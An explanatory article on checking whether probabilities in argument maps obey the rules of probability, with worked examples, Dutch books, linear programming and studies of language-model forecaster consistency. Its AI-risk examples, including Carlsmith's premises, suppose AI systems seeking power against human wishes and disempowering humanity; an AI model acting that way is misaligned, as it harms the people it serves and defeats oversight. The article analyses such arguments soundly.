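# Automated coherence checks on the probabilities attached to argument maps

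## Argument maps, credences and the rules of probability

An argument map is a diagram of claims in which links show which premises bear on which conclusions. Richard Whately suggested drawing arguments as trees in his *Elements of Logic* of 1826, lawyers and philosophers developed the technique over the following century and a half, and by 2013 there were more than 60 computer programs for making such diagrams. Most people draw them to see which claims the conclusion rests on and which assumptions the original text left unstated. Some authors also attach a probability to each claim. The rules of probability limit which combinations of probabilities connected claims can have, so software can check the numbers without knowing which of the claims are true. Such checks are attractive for arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where authors do publish probabilities and the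 events, if they ever happen, lie in the future.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument that can be mapped in three boxes. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The second is that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Together they imply the conclusion that AI systems will destroy humanity. The paper uses "destroy" loosely to cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. On the map, the two premises share one link to the conclusion because neither is enough to establish it alone.

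More boxes sit below these. Cappelen and colleagues support the first premise with the money and talent now going into AI research, and with the prospect that AI systems will speed up the improvement of AI. They support the second with the expectation that powerful systems' goals would conflict with human goals, because resources are scarce and humans plan to control AI. The map also includes objections, such as that humanity might ban the research, which would make the first premise false.

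### Two kinds of link

The link at the top of this map is an entailment, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Logicians call such an argument valid. The links lower down are weaker, because the reasons support a claim without guaranteeing it. Money and talent make it more likely that AI systems become extremely powerful, but the science could prove too hard even if the money keeps flowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the example of seeing a thousand white swans in a row, which makes it likely that all swans are white, though the next one may still be black. A map may use the same arrow for both kinds of link, although a check on the numbers can do a lot with an entailment and very little with mere support.

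### Credences and their rules

A credence is the probability that a person or a model assigns to a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A conditional credence is the probability assigned to one claim supposing that another is true. For example, let A stand for "AI systems become extremely powerful", D for "AI systems destroy humanity", and P(A) for someone's credence in A. Their conditional credence in D given A is usually defined as P(D given A) = P(A and D) / P(A), as long as P(A) is above 0. It is the share of P(A) that comes from futures in which AI also destroys humanity.

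Credences must satisfy three axioms. No credence may be below 0. A logical truth, such as "A or not A", must have credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. The rules that matter for argument maps all follow from these axioms and the definition of conditional credence.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
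| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | A at 0.9 puts "not A" at 0.1 |
| Entailment | If one claim entails another, the first cannot be the more probable | "Doom by 2050" cannot exceed "doom by 2100" |
| Chain rule | P(A and D) = P(A) × P(D given A) | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Total probability | P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A) + P(not A) × P(D given not A) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725 |
| Bounds on a conjunction | P(X and Y) is at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 (and never below 0), and at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y) | X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8 put "X and Y" between 0.7 and 0.8 |

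The credences in A and not A sum to 1 because "A or not A" has credence 1 and the two exclude each other. The chain rule is a rearrangement of the definition of conditional credence, and it extends to any number of steps if each new factor is conditional on everything before it. The law of total probability holds because D happens either with A or without A, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. The lower bound on a conjunction holds because "X and Y" fails only if X fails or Y fails. With X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, the probability of that is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so "X and Y" has a probability of at least 0.7.

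Probabilities can be multiplied along a chain without assuming independence (that the truth of one claim makes the other neither more nor less likely), provided that the second factor is a conditional credence, though people often suppose otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about the probability of an existential outcome that comes with a specified catastrophe. The total probability of an existential outcome also needs a second term for outcomes without that catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent disempowerment of humanity. An author may drop this term only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. An estimate that follows a single route is therefore a lower bound, as Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says of its own multi-premise argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead sums over two routes, which both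 begin with transformative AI and an AI takeover (p1 × p2). Doom then follows either because the AI is not well aligned (p3) or because it is aligned but not corrigible, that is, not open to correction (p4). The total is p1 p2 p3 + p1 p2 (1 − p3) p4, where the factor 1 − p3 prevents double counting by limiting the second route to cases in which the AI is aligned.

### What a valid argument passes on

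If two premises with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 together entail a conclusion, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7, because it is true whenever both premises are, and the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. The premises need not set an upper limit. For example, someone might have credence 0.9 that every model which passes a certain audit is safe, and 0.8 that a particular model passed. Her credence that this model is safe must then be at least 0.7, but it can be as high as 1, since the model could be safe even if the audit is worthless or the model never took it.

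If the premises are independent, the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities, 0.72. Many readers would give this as the probability of the conclusion, but it is only a lower bound, because the conclusion may still be true when a premise is false.

The argument about extremely powerful AI is harder to check because its second premise is an "if" claim, which can be given a probability in two ways. On the usual reading in elementary logic, "if A then D" is false only when A is true and D is false. With A at 0.9 and that claim at 0.8, the credence in D must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The upper limit follows from the entailment rule, since D entails "if A then D" and so cannot be more probable than it. But a person who says 0.8 may well mean P(D given A). In that case the chain rule gives exactly 0.72 for "A and D", and total probability puts D between 0.72 and 0.82,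 depending on how likely the person thinks it is that AI of lesser power destroys humanity. A credence of 0.71 in D therefore passes on the first reading and fails on the second, so a checker needs information about which reading the author intended.

The philosopher Ernest Adams stated the lower bound in a general form, using the uncertainty of a claim, which is 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The bound holds because a valid argument's conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Premises at 0.9 and 0.8 have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.3.

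This is reassuring only when there are few premises. Ten premises at 0.9 each have uncertainties that sum to 1, so the bound permits a conclusion with probability zero. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, note that this worst case can occur whenever the argument needs all its premises and they are consistent with one another. If the ten were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be about 0.35. But independence is a further assumption about the world that does not follow from logic, and Adams and Levine call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion has no assured probability without that assumption.

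Adding a box under a conclusion in an argument map does not necessarily make the conclusion less secure, because some premises may be redundant. In one of Adams and Levine's examples, a telephone survey reaches 1,000 people, of whom 629 report that they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all the reports, so a few wrong answers would undermine it. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer because it does not depend on any single report. Adams and Levine used this idea to derive a tighter bound on a conclusion's uncertainty, which gives less weight to a premise that others can replace and none to a premise that the argument does not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, and the conclusion "p, and either q or r". Adding the four uncertainties gives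 a maximum uncertainty of 9/11 for the conclusion. The argument does not need s, and leaving it out lowers the maximum to 5/11. The conclusion also needs only one of q and r, and the probability that both are false is at most 2/11, so the maximum falls to 3/11.

Adams's bound is only a lower bound. In work published from 1965 onwards, Theodore Hailperin showed how to use linear programming to compute the tightest possible lower and upper bounds on the probability of any conclusion, even when the premises' probabilities are themselves ranges. The result is usually an interval rather than a single number, and Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study how that interval tends to widen as premises accumulate. A coherence check therefore tends to allow a wider range of probabilities for the conclusion of a valid argument when the argument is longer.

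### What a "supports" link passes on

Bare support constrains the numbers far less. The natural translation of "R supports A" is that A is more probable given R than it is overall, by some unspecified amount: P(A given R) > P(A). If the map records only a credence in R and a credence in A, any pair of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with this inequality. Someone may have credence 0.05 that AI systems will speed up AI research (R) and 0.95 that AI systems will become extremely powerful (A), or the other way round, and still consistently say that R supports A.

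The link between R and A constrains their credences once the author adds conditional credences. Suppose R has a credence of 0.6, and A has 0.95 if R is true and 0.5 if R is false. The law of total probability then fixes A at 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. If the map shows 0.9 for A, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, though the rule doesn't identify which. Without any credence in R, the two conditional credences would still confine A to the range from 0.5 to 0.95.

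Few authors will want to supply all the numbers that a full check would need. Three reasons for one claim can be true or false in eight combinations, and the credence in the claim may differ in each, because reasons can overlap or undercut one another. A map that consists mostly of "supports" and "objects to" arrows, with one number per box, leaves out these separate credences, so almost any numbers in the boxes can pass a check.

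### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits them all. In the example with R, no distribution has R at 0.6, the two conditional credences at 0.95 and 0.5, and A at 0.9, so that set is incoherent. A coherence check tests whether credences in logically related claims are coherent.

Accuracy is how close credences are to the truth. A common measure of it is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. Calibration is how closely credences match frequencies. For example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.7 turn out true. Coherence can be checked without the outcomes needed to measure accuracy and calibration, which is the main reason to check it for events that have not happened.

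A coherent forecaster may still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, imagine one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 per cent. Every credence that follows from this certainty is 0 or 1, and the whole set fits a single probability distribution, but the forecasts are useless. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found something similar after training language models to be more coherent. A model with seven billion parameters combined near-zero incoherence with near-maximal confidence on most items, and Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent coherence was not calibration.

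The classic objection to incoherent credences is that they expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets, priced at her own credences, that loses her money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, in which a person has credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. At those prices she pays $1.02 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1.

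The same thing can happen across an entailment. Suppose she puts 0.9 on A, 0.8 on "if A then D" in the elementary-logic sense, and only 0.5 on D. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on each premise, for $1.70 in total, and buys a $1 bet on D from her for 50 cents, so she is down $1.20. If both premises are true, she collects $2 but owes $1, because D is also true. The premises cannot both be false, so the only other possibility is that one is true, and then she collects at most $1. Either way she recovers no more than $1 and loses at least 20 cents, which is the gap between her 0.5 and the floor of 0.7.

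A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti establishes that credences are coherent exactly when no one can make a Dutch book against them. One half of this result, known as the Dutch Book theorem, is that every violation of the axioms exposes a person to some Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the other half in 1955, which is that if credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss.

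Philosophers disagree about how much this theorem shows about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss is sure only if someone actually places the bets, that an incoherent person can decline to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would hand her a sure gain. These objections don't affect the theorem's use as a test, because the bets are then imaginary and a guaranteed loss only shows that no probability distribution fits the numbers. But whether a loss is certain depends on which outcomes count as possible, and argument-mapping software can use only the logical relations that someone has entered. If the claims in two boxes contradict each other but the map has no link between them, a person can assign 0.8 to both and the check will find no error.

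## How an automated check finds and measures a violation

To check an argument map, a program needs the claims, the logical relations between them and a credence for each claim. It searches for a probability distribution that fits all the credences. If there is none, it calculates how far the credences are from the nearest coherent set and lists the ones that conflict.

An argument map might contain three claims about one country in the years up to 2035. A is that the country lets an AI system fire its missiles without human approval. B is that the country's radar reports an attack that is not happening. C is that the country fires missiles at another country by mistake. Suppose someone has illustrative credences of 0.8 in A, 0.5 in B given A, and 0.4 in C given both. By the chain rule, their credence in "A and B and C" should be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is a decomposed estimate, calculated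 from credences in the premises. When asked about C on its own, the person gives a direct estimate of 0.10. The two estimates conflict, because C is true whenever A, B and C are all true, so its probability must be at least 0.16.

### Turning boxes into events

As worded, C could happen without A or B. An officer might misread the radar, or a software fault might launch a missile when the radar shows nothing. The decomposed estimate is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of C. If C instead read "the country's AI system fires missiles without human approval because of a false radar report", it could not happen without A and B, and its probability would be exactly 0.16. The arrows on the map might look the same in both cases, so the author has to state separately whether the premises are necessary for the conclusion.

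Each claim also needs a deadline and a clear test of whether it came true. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models by asking them for probabilities of events. They stored each question with a title, a resolution date and a paragraph of criteria for a "yes". Even so, a question can be ambiguous. One of their examples is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. Two forecasters could disagree only because one relied on the title and the other on the criteria, and a check that compared their answers with other credences would count the difference caused by the extra year as incoherence.

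### Asking for each credence separately

When the credences come from a language model, the program requests each one in a new session, so the model has no access to the other questions or its earlier answers. If it gets related questions together, the model can make its credences consistent with one another. When Andrews and Sarkar put fourteen related questions to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. They used separate sessions for their main results because, in practice, different users ask related questions without seeing one another's conversations.

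The rest of the prompt should stay the same. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model's probabilities should agree across roles. Irrelevant details can also affect the answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%.

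Conditional credences need questions such as "Given that A happens, will B happen?" Paleka and colleagues allow three outcomes for such a question: yes, no, and void if A does not happen. This matches a bet on B in which both sides get their money back if A does not happen.

Published human estimates are rarely made separately. An author who assigns all the probabilities in a map can see them together and adjust them until they are consistent, so passing the check shows less about how the author would have answered each question alone.

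### Searching for a distribution that fits

The program next lists the possible worlds, the combinations of true and false that the logical relations allow. Three logically unrelated claims give eight worlds. The credences in A, in B given A, and in C given both determine much of how probability is spread over these worlds.

| Worlds | Number of worlds | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all true | 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
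| A and B true, C false | 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| A true, B false, C either way | 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| A false, B and C either way | 4 | 0.20 |

C is true in one world, which has probability 0.16, and false in another, which has probability 0.24. The person has said nothing about C in the remaining worlds, which have a total probability of 0.60, so any share of that 0.60 could go to worlds where C is true. The probability of C can therefore be anything from 0.16 to 0.76, and a direct estimate of 0.10 fails the check because it is below that range.

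A direct estimate of 0.25 passes, because the program can assign the remaining 0.09 to mistaken launches that happen without A or without B. But if the map records that C cannot happen unless both A and B do, that rules out three of the eight worlds and fixes the probability of C at exactly 0.16. The estimate of 0.25 then fails too, even though none of the four numbers has changed.

For larger maps, the program uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, sets out the general form of the problem, which George Boole first posed in the nineteenth century. The unknowns are the probabilities of the worlds, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1. For each claim, the probabilities of the worlds where it is true must sum to the stated credence. A conditional credence also gives a linear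 equation. If P(B given A) is 0.5, then P(A and B) − 0.5 × P(A) must equal 0.

The credences can also be ranges. In one of Finger's examples, three people observe an ant colony. One reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, another that at most a third have mandibles or cannot carry leaves, and the last that at most 15% have mandibles. It isn't obvious whether all three can be right, but the linear program finds a distribution that satisfies them, in which 70% of the ants can carry leaves and have no mandibles.

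A check should test all the credences together, because a set can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. Finger describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, while each gene is found in 60% of patients. For any two of the genes, the doctor's hypothesis implies that every patient has at least one, which is possible when each appears in 60% of patients. But the hypothesis also implies that patients have an average of at least 2 of the three genes, and three genes at 60% give an average of only 1.8. The hypothesis is therefore inconsistent with the data, but a program that compared the genes two at a time would not detect this.

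### Measuring the misfit with bets

By de Finetti's theorem, a set of credences that fits no distribution is open to a Dutch book. In the missile example, a bettor can construct one by selling bets on A, on B given A, and on C given A and B, and buying a bet on C at a price of 0.10. A bet's stake is what it pays if it wins. The table gives the bettor's gain or loss on each bet.

| Bet | A false | A true, B false | A and B true, C false | All true |
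|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell A, stake 0.2, for 0.16 | +0.16 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Sell B given A, stake 0.4, for 0.20 | called off | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sell C given A and B, stake 1, for 0.40 | called off | called off | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Buy C, stake 1, for 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The columns where A or B is false assume that C is also false. If C is true there, the bettor wins a further 1. So whatever happens, the bettor gains at least 0.06, the gap between 0.16 and 0.10. Each stake equals the price of the next bet in the chain, so the three sales together have the same effect as selling a single bet on "A and B and C" for 0.16. The bettor sells C given both for 0.40, so the stake on B given A is 0.40. That bet sells for 0.20, so the stake on A is 0.20.

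The guaranteed gain can't measure incoherence on its own, because multiplying every stake by a thousand also multiplies the gain by a thousand. Andrews and Sarkar therefore limit the total stake to 1. The bets in the table have a total stake of 2.6, so they guarantee about 0.023 per unit staked.

The formula that Andrews and Sarkar use covers only unconditional claims:

arbitrage profit = max over stakes b of [ min over worlds j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

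Here pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in world j and 0 if it is false. The sum is the bettor's profit in one world. The minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst world, and the maximum is over all ways of placing the bets.

Applying the formula to the missile example requires the probabilities that the conditional credences imply, which are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for "A and B" and 0.16 for "A and B and C". The direct estimate of C is 0.10. The bettor buys C with a stake of 0.5, for 0.05, and sells "A and B and C" with a stake of 0.5, for 0.08. Whenever the bettor pays out on the bet sold, the bet on C pays the same amount, so the bettor keeps at least 0.03. This is lower than 0.06, the difference between 0.16 and 0.10, only because the bettor must split a total stake of 1 between two bets.

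The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the stated credences to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest change to any single credence. In the example, the credences become coherent if C rises to 0.13 and "A and B and C" falls to 0.13. The largest change is 0.03, and it can't be smaller because the two credences are 0.06 apart, so at least one must change by 0.03 or more.

A game between the bettor and an opponent shows why the two quantities are always equal. The opponent chooses a probability distribution over the worlds to make the bettor's average profit as low as possible. If the bettor chooses the stakes first, the opponent can do no better than to put all the probability on the bettor's worst world, because an average is never below the lowest value in it. The bettor's guaranteed profit is therefore the same as before. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such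 games, implies that the outcome is also the same if the opponent chooses first, because the profit is linear in both the stakes and the probabilities. The bettor then knows the distribution and does best by putting the whole stake on the claim whose price is furthest from its probability, which gives an average profit equal to that gap. The opponent's best choice is therefore the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent set.

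Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about the next day's return on a stock. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. A bettor who buys the two narrow ranges and sells the wide one, with a third of the total stake on each, makes about 0.011 per unit of total stake for certain.

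The bets also show which credences conflict, because the bettor bets only on those. In the missile example, the bettor does not bet on A or on "A and B". But the program cannot determine which of the conflicting credences is wrong.

This kind of test checks a set of credences against everything the rules of probability imply about them. Andrews points out that if the credences pass, no further test of the same data can show them to be incoherent. Asking more questions may still reveal a conflict, and Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

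### Ten smaller checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, each applying one rule to a group of two to four questions, rather than testing a whole set at once. In the table, X, Y and Z stand for any claims.

| Check | What the credences must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(Y), if X and Y are equivalent |
| Consequence | P(X) ≤ P(Y), if X entails Y |
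| AndOr | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) |
| And | P(X and Y) is at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 (and never below 0), and at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y) |
| Or | P(X or Y) is at least the larger of P(X) and P(Y), and at most P(X) + P(Y) (and never above 1) |
| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) |
| Cond | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) |
| CondCond | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) |
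| ExpEvidence | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × (1 − P(Y)) |

If the missile map records that C requires A and B, CondCond covers the example, because C is equivalent to "A and B and C". Otherwise no single check in the table covers it. The program would have to ask for the probability of "A and B and C" as an extra question, apply CondCond to the answer, and then use Consequence to test whether the answer is higher than the direct estimate of C.

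Hardly any forecaster would pass these checks exactly. An election model might give a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues don't consider that a reason to reject the model. They therefore measure the size of each violation in two ways and count it only if it exceeds a threshold.

**The arbitrage metric.** This metric also measures a bettor's guaranteed profit, but it limits the profit differently from the formula of Andrews and Sarkar. The credences are the opening prices of an automated market, and the prices move as the bettor trades. If the bettor moves the price of a claim from p to q, the reward is log(q/p) if the claim turns out true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it turns out false. Because each trade makes the next one less favourable, the total profit is finite without any limit on the stakes. The score is the largest profit that the bettor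 can guarantee. For a claim with credence x whose negation has credence y, Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula:

score = −2 log( √(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y) )

If x and y sum to 1, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 and the score is 0. Credences of 0.5 and 0.51 score about 0.0001, while 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, which corresponds to giving a Democratic and a Republican win in a US presidential election probabilities that total 110%.

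The logarithms make the metric stricter near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 in a claim and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they score higher, at about 0.057. This is deliberate, because a forecaster who says 0.01 where 0.11 would be coherent has put the chance at one in a hundred instead of about one in nine. Paleka and colleagues criticise earlier measures that treated the two cases alike.

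**The frequentist metric.** Here Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Even this forecaster's answers would be slightly incoherent, because a separate batch of runs gives each answer its own sampling error. The metric divides the size of the violation by the error that such a forecaster would typically make. For negation it is:

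score = |x + y − 1| / √( x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) + 0.001 )

The small constant prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain. The threshold is 0.129, which a forecaster who runs 400 simulations per question would exceed only about 1% of the time. A credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.59 in its negation gives a score of 0.128, which just passes.

The two thresholds nearly agree when a claim and its negation both have credences around 0.5, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose again that C requires A and B, and that the decomposed estimate is 0.16 and the direct estimate is 0.10, when the two should be equal. The score is about 0.149 on the frequentist metric, which is a violation, but only about 0.008 on the arbitrage metric, which is not. These scores use the exact formula for Cond and treat "A and B" as a single claim at 0.4. The direct estimate would have to fall to about 0.09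 to be a violation on the arbitrage metric. A forecaster's failure rate therefore means little unless the metric and threshold are also reported.

Small checks can also miss a violation when it is split between them. If C does not require A and B, and the person puts "A and B and C" at 0.13, CondCond compares 0.16 with 0.13 and Consequence compares 0.13 with 0.10. Each comparison scores about 0.07 on the frequentist metric, and both pass. Yet the premises still imply a probability of at least 0.16 for C, and the direct estimate is 0.10. A linear program over all the numbers would report the conflict, but someone would still have to decide how much of it is noise.

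The figure of 400 simulations was chosen to set how strict the check is, and Paleka and colleagues say it does not estimate any particular forecaster's noise. Some models may need less allowance for noise than it gives them. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their main questions five times, and 95% of its answers were identical all five times. Averaging the answers made them only modestly more coherent, so most of that model's incoherence did not come from random variation between runs.

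### Generating related questions and verifying them

A single forecast can't be incoherent unless it falls outside the range from 0 to 1, so to test a forecaster on an election question, the program needs other questions with a known logical relation to it. The safest method is to construct the events so that their relations are certain. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns on a stock into four ranges and asked about every combination of them, so the ranges determined how the events were related. This works for numbers, but most claims in an argument map don't divide so neatly.

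Paleka and colleagues instead had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write the related questions. They started with questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, questions based on news articles, and questions that a model had invented. GPT-4o then wrote negations, paraphrases and combinations of these. It combined a question about whether the United States would pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028 with one about whether Canada would adopt a national AI policy by the same date, producing a question about whether both would happen. Ordinary software calculated the new deadline, for example by taking the later of the two original dates.

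These combinations are hard to write. Paleka and colleagues advised GPT-4o to use the form "Will either of the following occur?" because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a question about which of the two will happen. The combined question also has to keep every detail of both sets of criteria, since the forecaster will not see the originals. Some combinations are grammatical but pointless, such as whether a candidate will win an election and someone will break the men's deadlift record. GPT-4o therefore scored how relevant the questions in each proposed combination were to one another, and the researchers kept the best 200 of 2,000 combinations for each check. The model also rejected groups without the intended relation, such as a supposed negation whose criteria were not the opposite of the original's.

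If the check uses a wrong relation, a coherent forecaster may appear incoherent. For example, a model may list the possible winners of an election and leave out a minor candidate. If a forecaster gives that candidate a 5% chance, the probabilities of the listed candidates will add up to 95% instead of 100%, and the check will report a false violation.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how often this sort of error survives. For each original question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related question: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. A language model then judged whether the questions in each group were related as intended.

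| Kind of group | Groups written | Groups the judge approved | Errors in 50 approved groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0 |
| Chain of increasingly general events | 1,587 | 1,562 | 0 |
| Alternatives, exactly one of which must happen | 404 | 369 | 0 |

Sets of alternatives were the hardest to write, since the judge rejected about 9% of them. Yuan and colleagues then read 50 randomly chosen approved groups of each kind and found no errors. This is encouraging, but a sample of 50 does not rule out an error rate as high as 5.8%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of drawing no faulty groups. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to about 2%, but this assumes that the three kinds are equally common. Sets of alternatives, where errors seem most likely, made up only about a tenth of the approved groups.

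These methods also solve a different problem, because they write new questions to fit a relation chosen in advance. An argument map already contains claims, and someone has to work out how they are related. Yuan and colleagues take the relations between events as given and suggest as future work that a model could learn to identify which events are related and how.

### The cost of a complete check

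The number of worlds can double with each new claim. Ten claims have up to 1,024 worlds, which an ordinary computer handles easily, but twenty can have about a million and forty about a trillion. Logical relations between the claims can greatly reduce the number. The fourteen events that Andrews and Sarkar asked about for a single day have only four worlds, because the return must fall in one of four ranges. Over four days, the number rises to 256.

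The check can become slow because the list of worlds grows exponentially. Andrews notes that the time the linear program takes grows only as a polynomial in the numbers of worlds and events, so it stays manageable as long as the list does. Finger explains that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-complete even for some sets of claims whose logical consistency is easy to check. Conditional credences leave it in the same class unless a single constraint combines credences with different conditions, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder.

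Finger cites a proof that if a set of k credences is coherent, some distribution that fits them gives a positive probability to at most k + 1 worlds. For forty claims with one credence each, 41 worlds out of a trillion are enough. Finding those worlds is hard, but confirming that they fit the credences is quick.

A technique called column generation searches for them without writing out the full list. Each world is a column in the table of numbers that the linear program works on. In the version Finger describes, the program starts with k + 1 columns that fit the credences but may stand for impossible worlds, such as one where C is true without the premises it requires. It then tries to move all the probability away from the impossible worlds. At each step, a logic solver looks for a possible world that would help, and the program adds it to the table. If the probability on impossible worlds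 reaches zero, the credences are coherent. If it is still above zero and no remaining world would help, the credences are incoherent. If the search ends early, the table stays small, which saves memory and time. But the logical question the solver must answer at each step may be hard, so the method doesn't remove the worst cases.

The shape of the map can save much more work. Suppose two groups of claims share only one claim, and every credence and logical relation lies within one group or the other. If each group is coherent and both give the shared claim the same probability, the whole set is coherent. The two groups' distributions can be combined into one for the whole set by treating the groups as independent given whether the shared claim is true. The author doesn't have to believe they are independent, since coherence requires only that some distribution fits.

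Many argument maps have roughly this shape, because each claim connects directly only to the few premises below it. For example, 41 claims could form a chain of 20 groups of three, in which each group shares one claim with the next. If the author has given a credence for every shared claim, the program can check the groups one at a time, using 20 × 8 = 160 worlds instead of about two trillion. When links run across the map, such as when one objection bears on premises in several distant groups, the program may have to check those groups together, and the number of worlds doubles with each claim it adds.

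## AI risk arguments with numbers attached, and which of them can fail a check

A check can find a conflict only if a map contains more estimates than are needed to determine its probabilities. For two claims, A and D, any credences in A, in D given A, and in D given not A determine the credence in D by the law of total probability. If software calculates it from these three, the result is always consistent with them, so a conflict can arise only if someone also estimates the credence in D directly.

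In an argument map of any size, if every claim has a credence for each combination of truth values of the claims directly below it, the chain rule combines those credences into one coherent probability distribution, however strange they are. Whether a published AI risk argument can fail a coherence check therefore depends on where the number on its conclusion came from.

### Carlsmith's six premises

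Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware. Its conclusion is that by 2070 such systems will seek power against human wishes and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each credence in the table is conditional on all the premises above it.

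| Premise | What it claims, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
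| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Such failures grow until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the argument, quotes him as calling this a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". In a discussion of the draft, he gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. The 5% passes a coherence check, but a total of 0.5% would also have passed if he had put Disempowerment at 4%.

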